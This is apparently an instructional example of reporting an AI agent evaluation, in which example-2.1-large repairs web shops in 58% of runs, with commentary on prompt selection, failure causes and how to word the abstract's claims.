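> We tested example-2.1-large, the developer's strongest public model, through the developer's own service from 3 to 9 March 2026, with default sampling settings and the usual safeguards. Reasoning was set to high. The model worked in a ReAct scaffold with a command line, no internet access and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. We looked closely at 4 tasks, tried 12 system prompts on 150 others and kept the best prompt. We then ran it five times on each of the remaining 46 tasks. A run succeeded if a program could place a test order at the end. We checked 30 of the program's results by hand and found no errors. The model succeeded in 133 of 230 runs (58%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 70%) and at least once on 34 of the 46 tasks. With the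 first prompt we wrote, it succeeded in 113 of 230 runs (49%). Of the 97 failed runs with the best prompt, 21 ran out of tokens and 6 were refusals. We have no human results for comparison. The prompts and all transcripts are available.

The best prompt scored 9 points higher than the first, and luck in choosing the prompt can't have inflated this gap, because the final tasks played no part in the choice. If every run that hit the limit or ended in a refusal had succeeded, the score would have been 160 out of 230, or 70%. Those two causes therefore lowered the score by at most 12 points, and anyone who thinks the model can do much better would need to identify another obstacle. The 58% is the relevant figure for a shop owner who would let the model try once, while the 34 tasks out of 46 are more relevant to someone who can test each repair and start again.

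The abstract of such a paper should state that example-2.1-large repaired the shop in 58% of runs with a command line and high reasoning effort. Because the test covered only one model, "AI can repair web shops" and "AI cannot reliably repair web shops" would both be unfounded.
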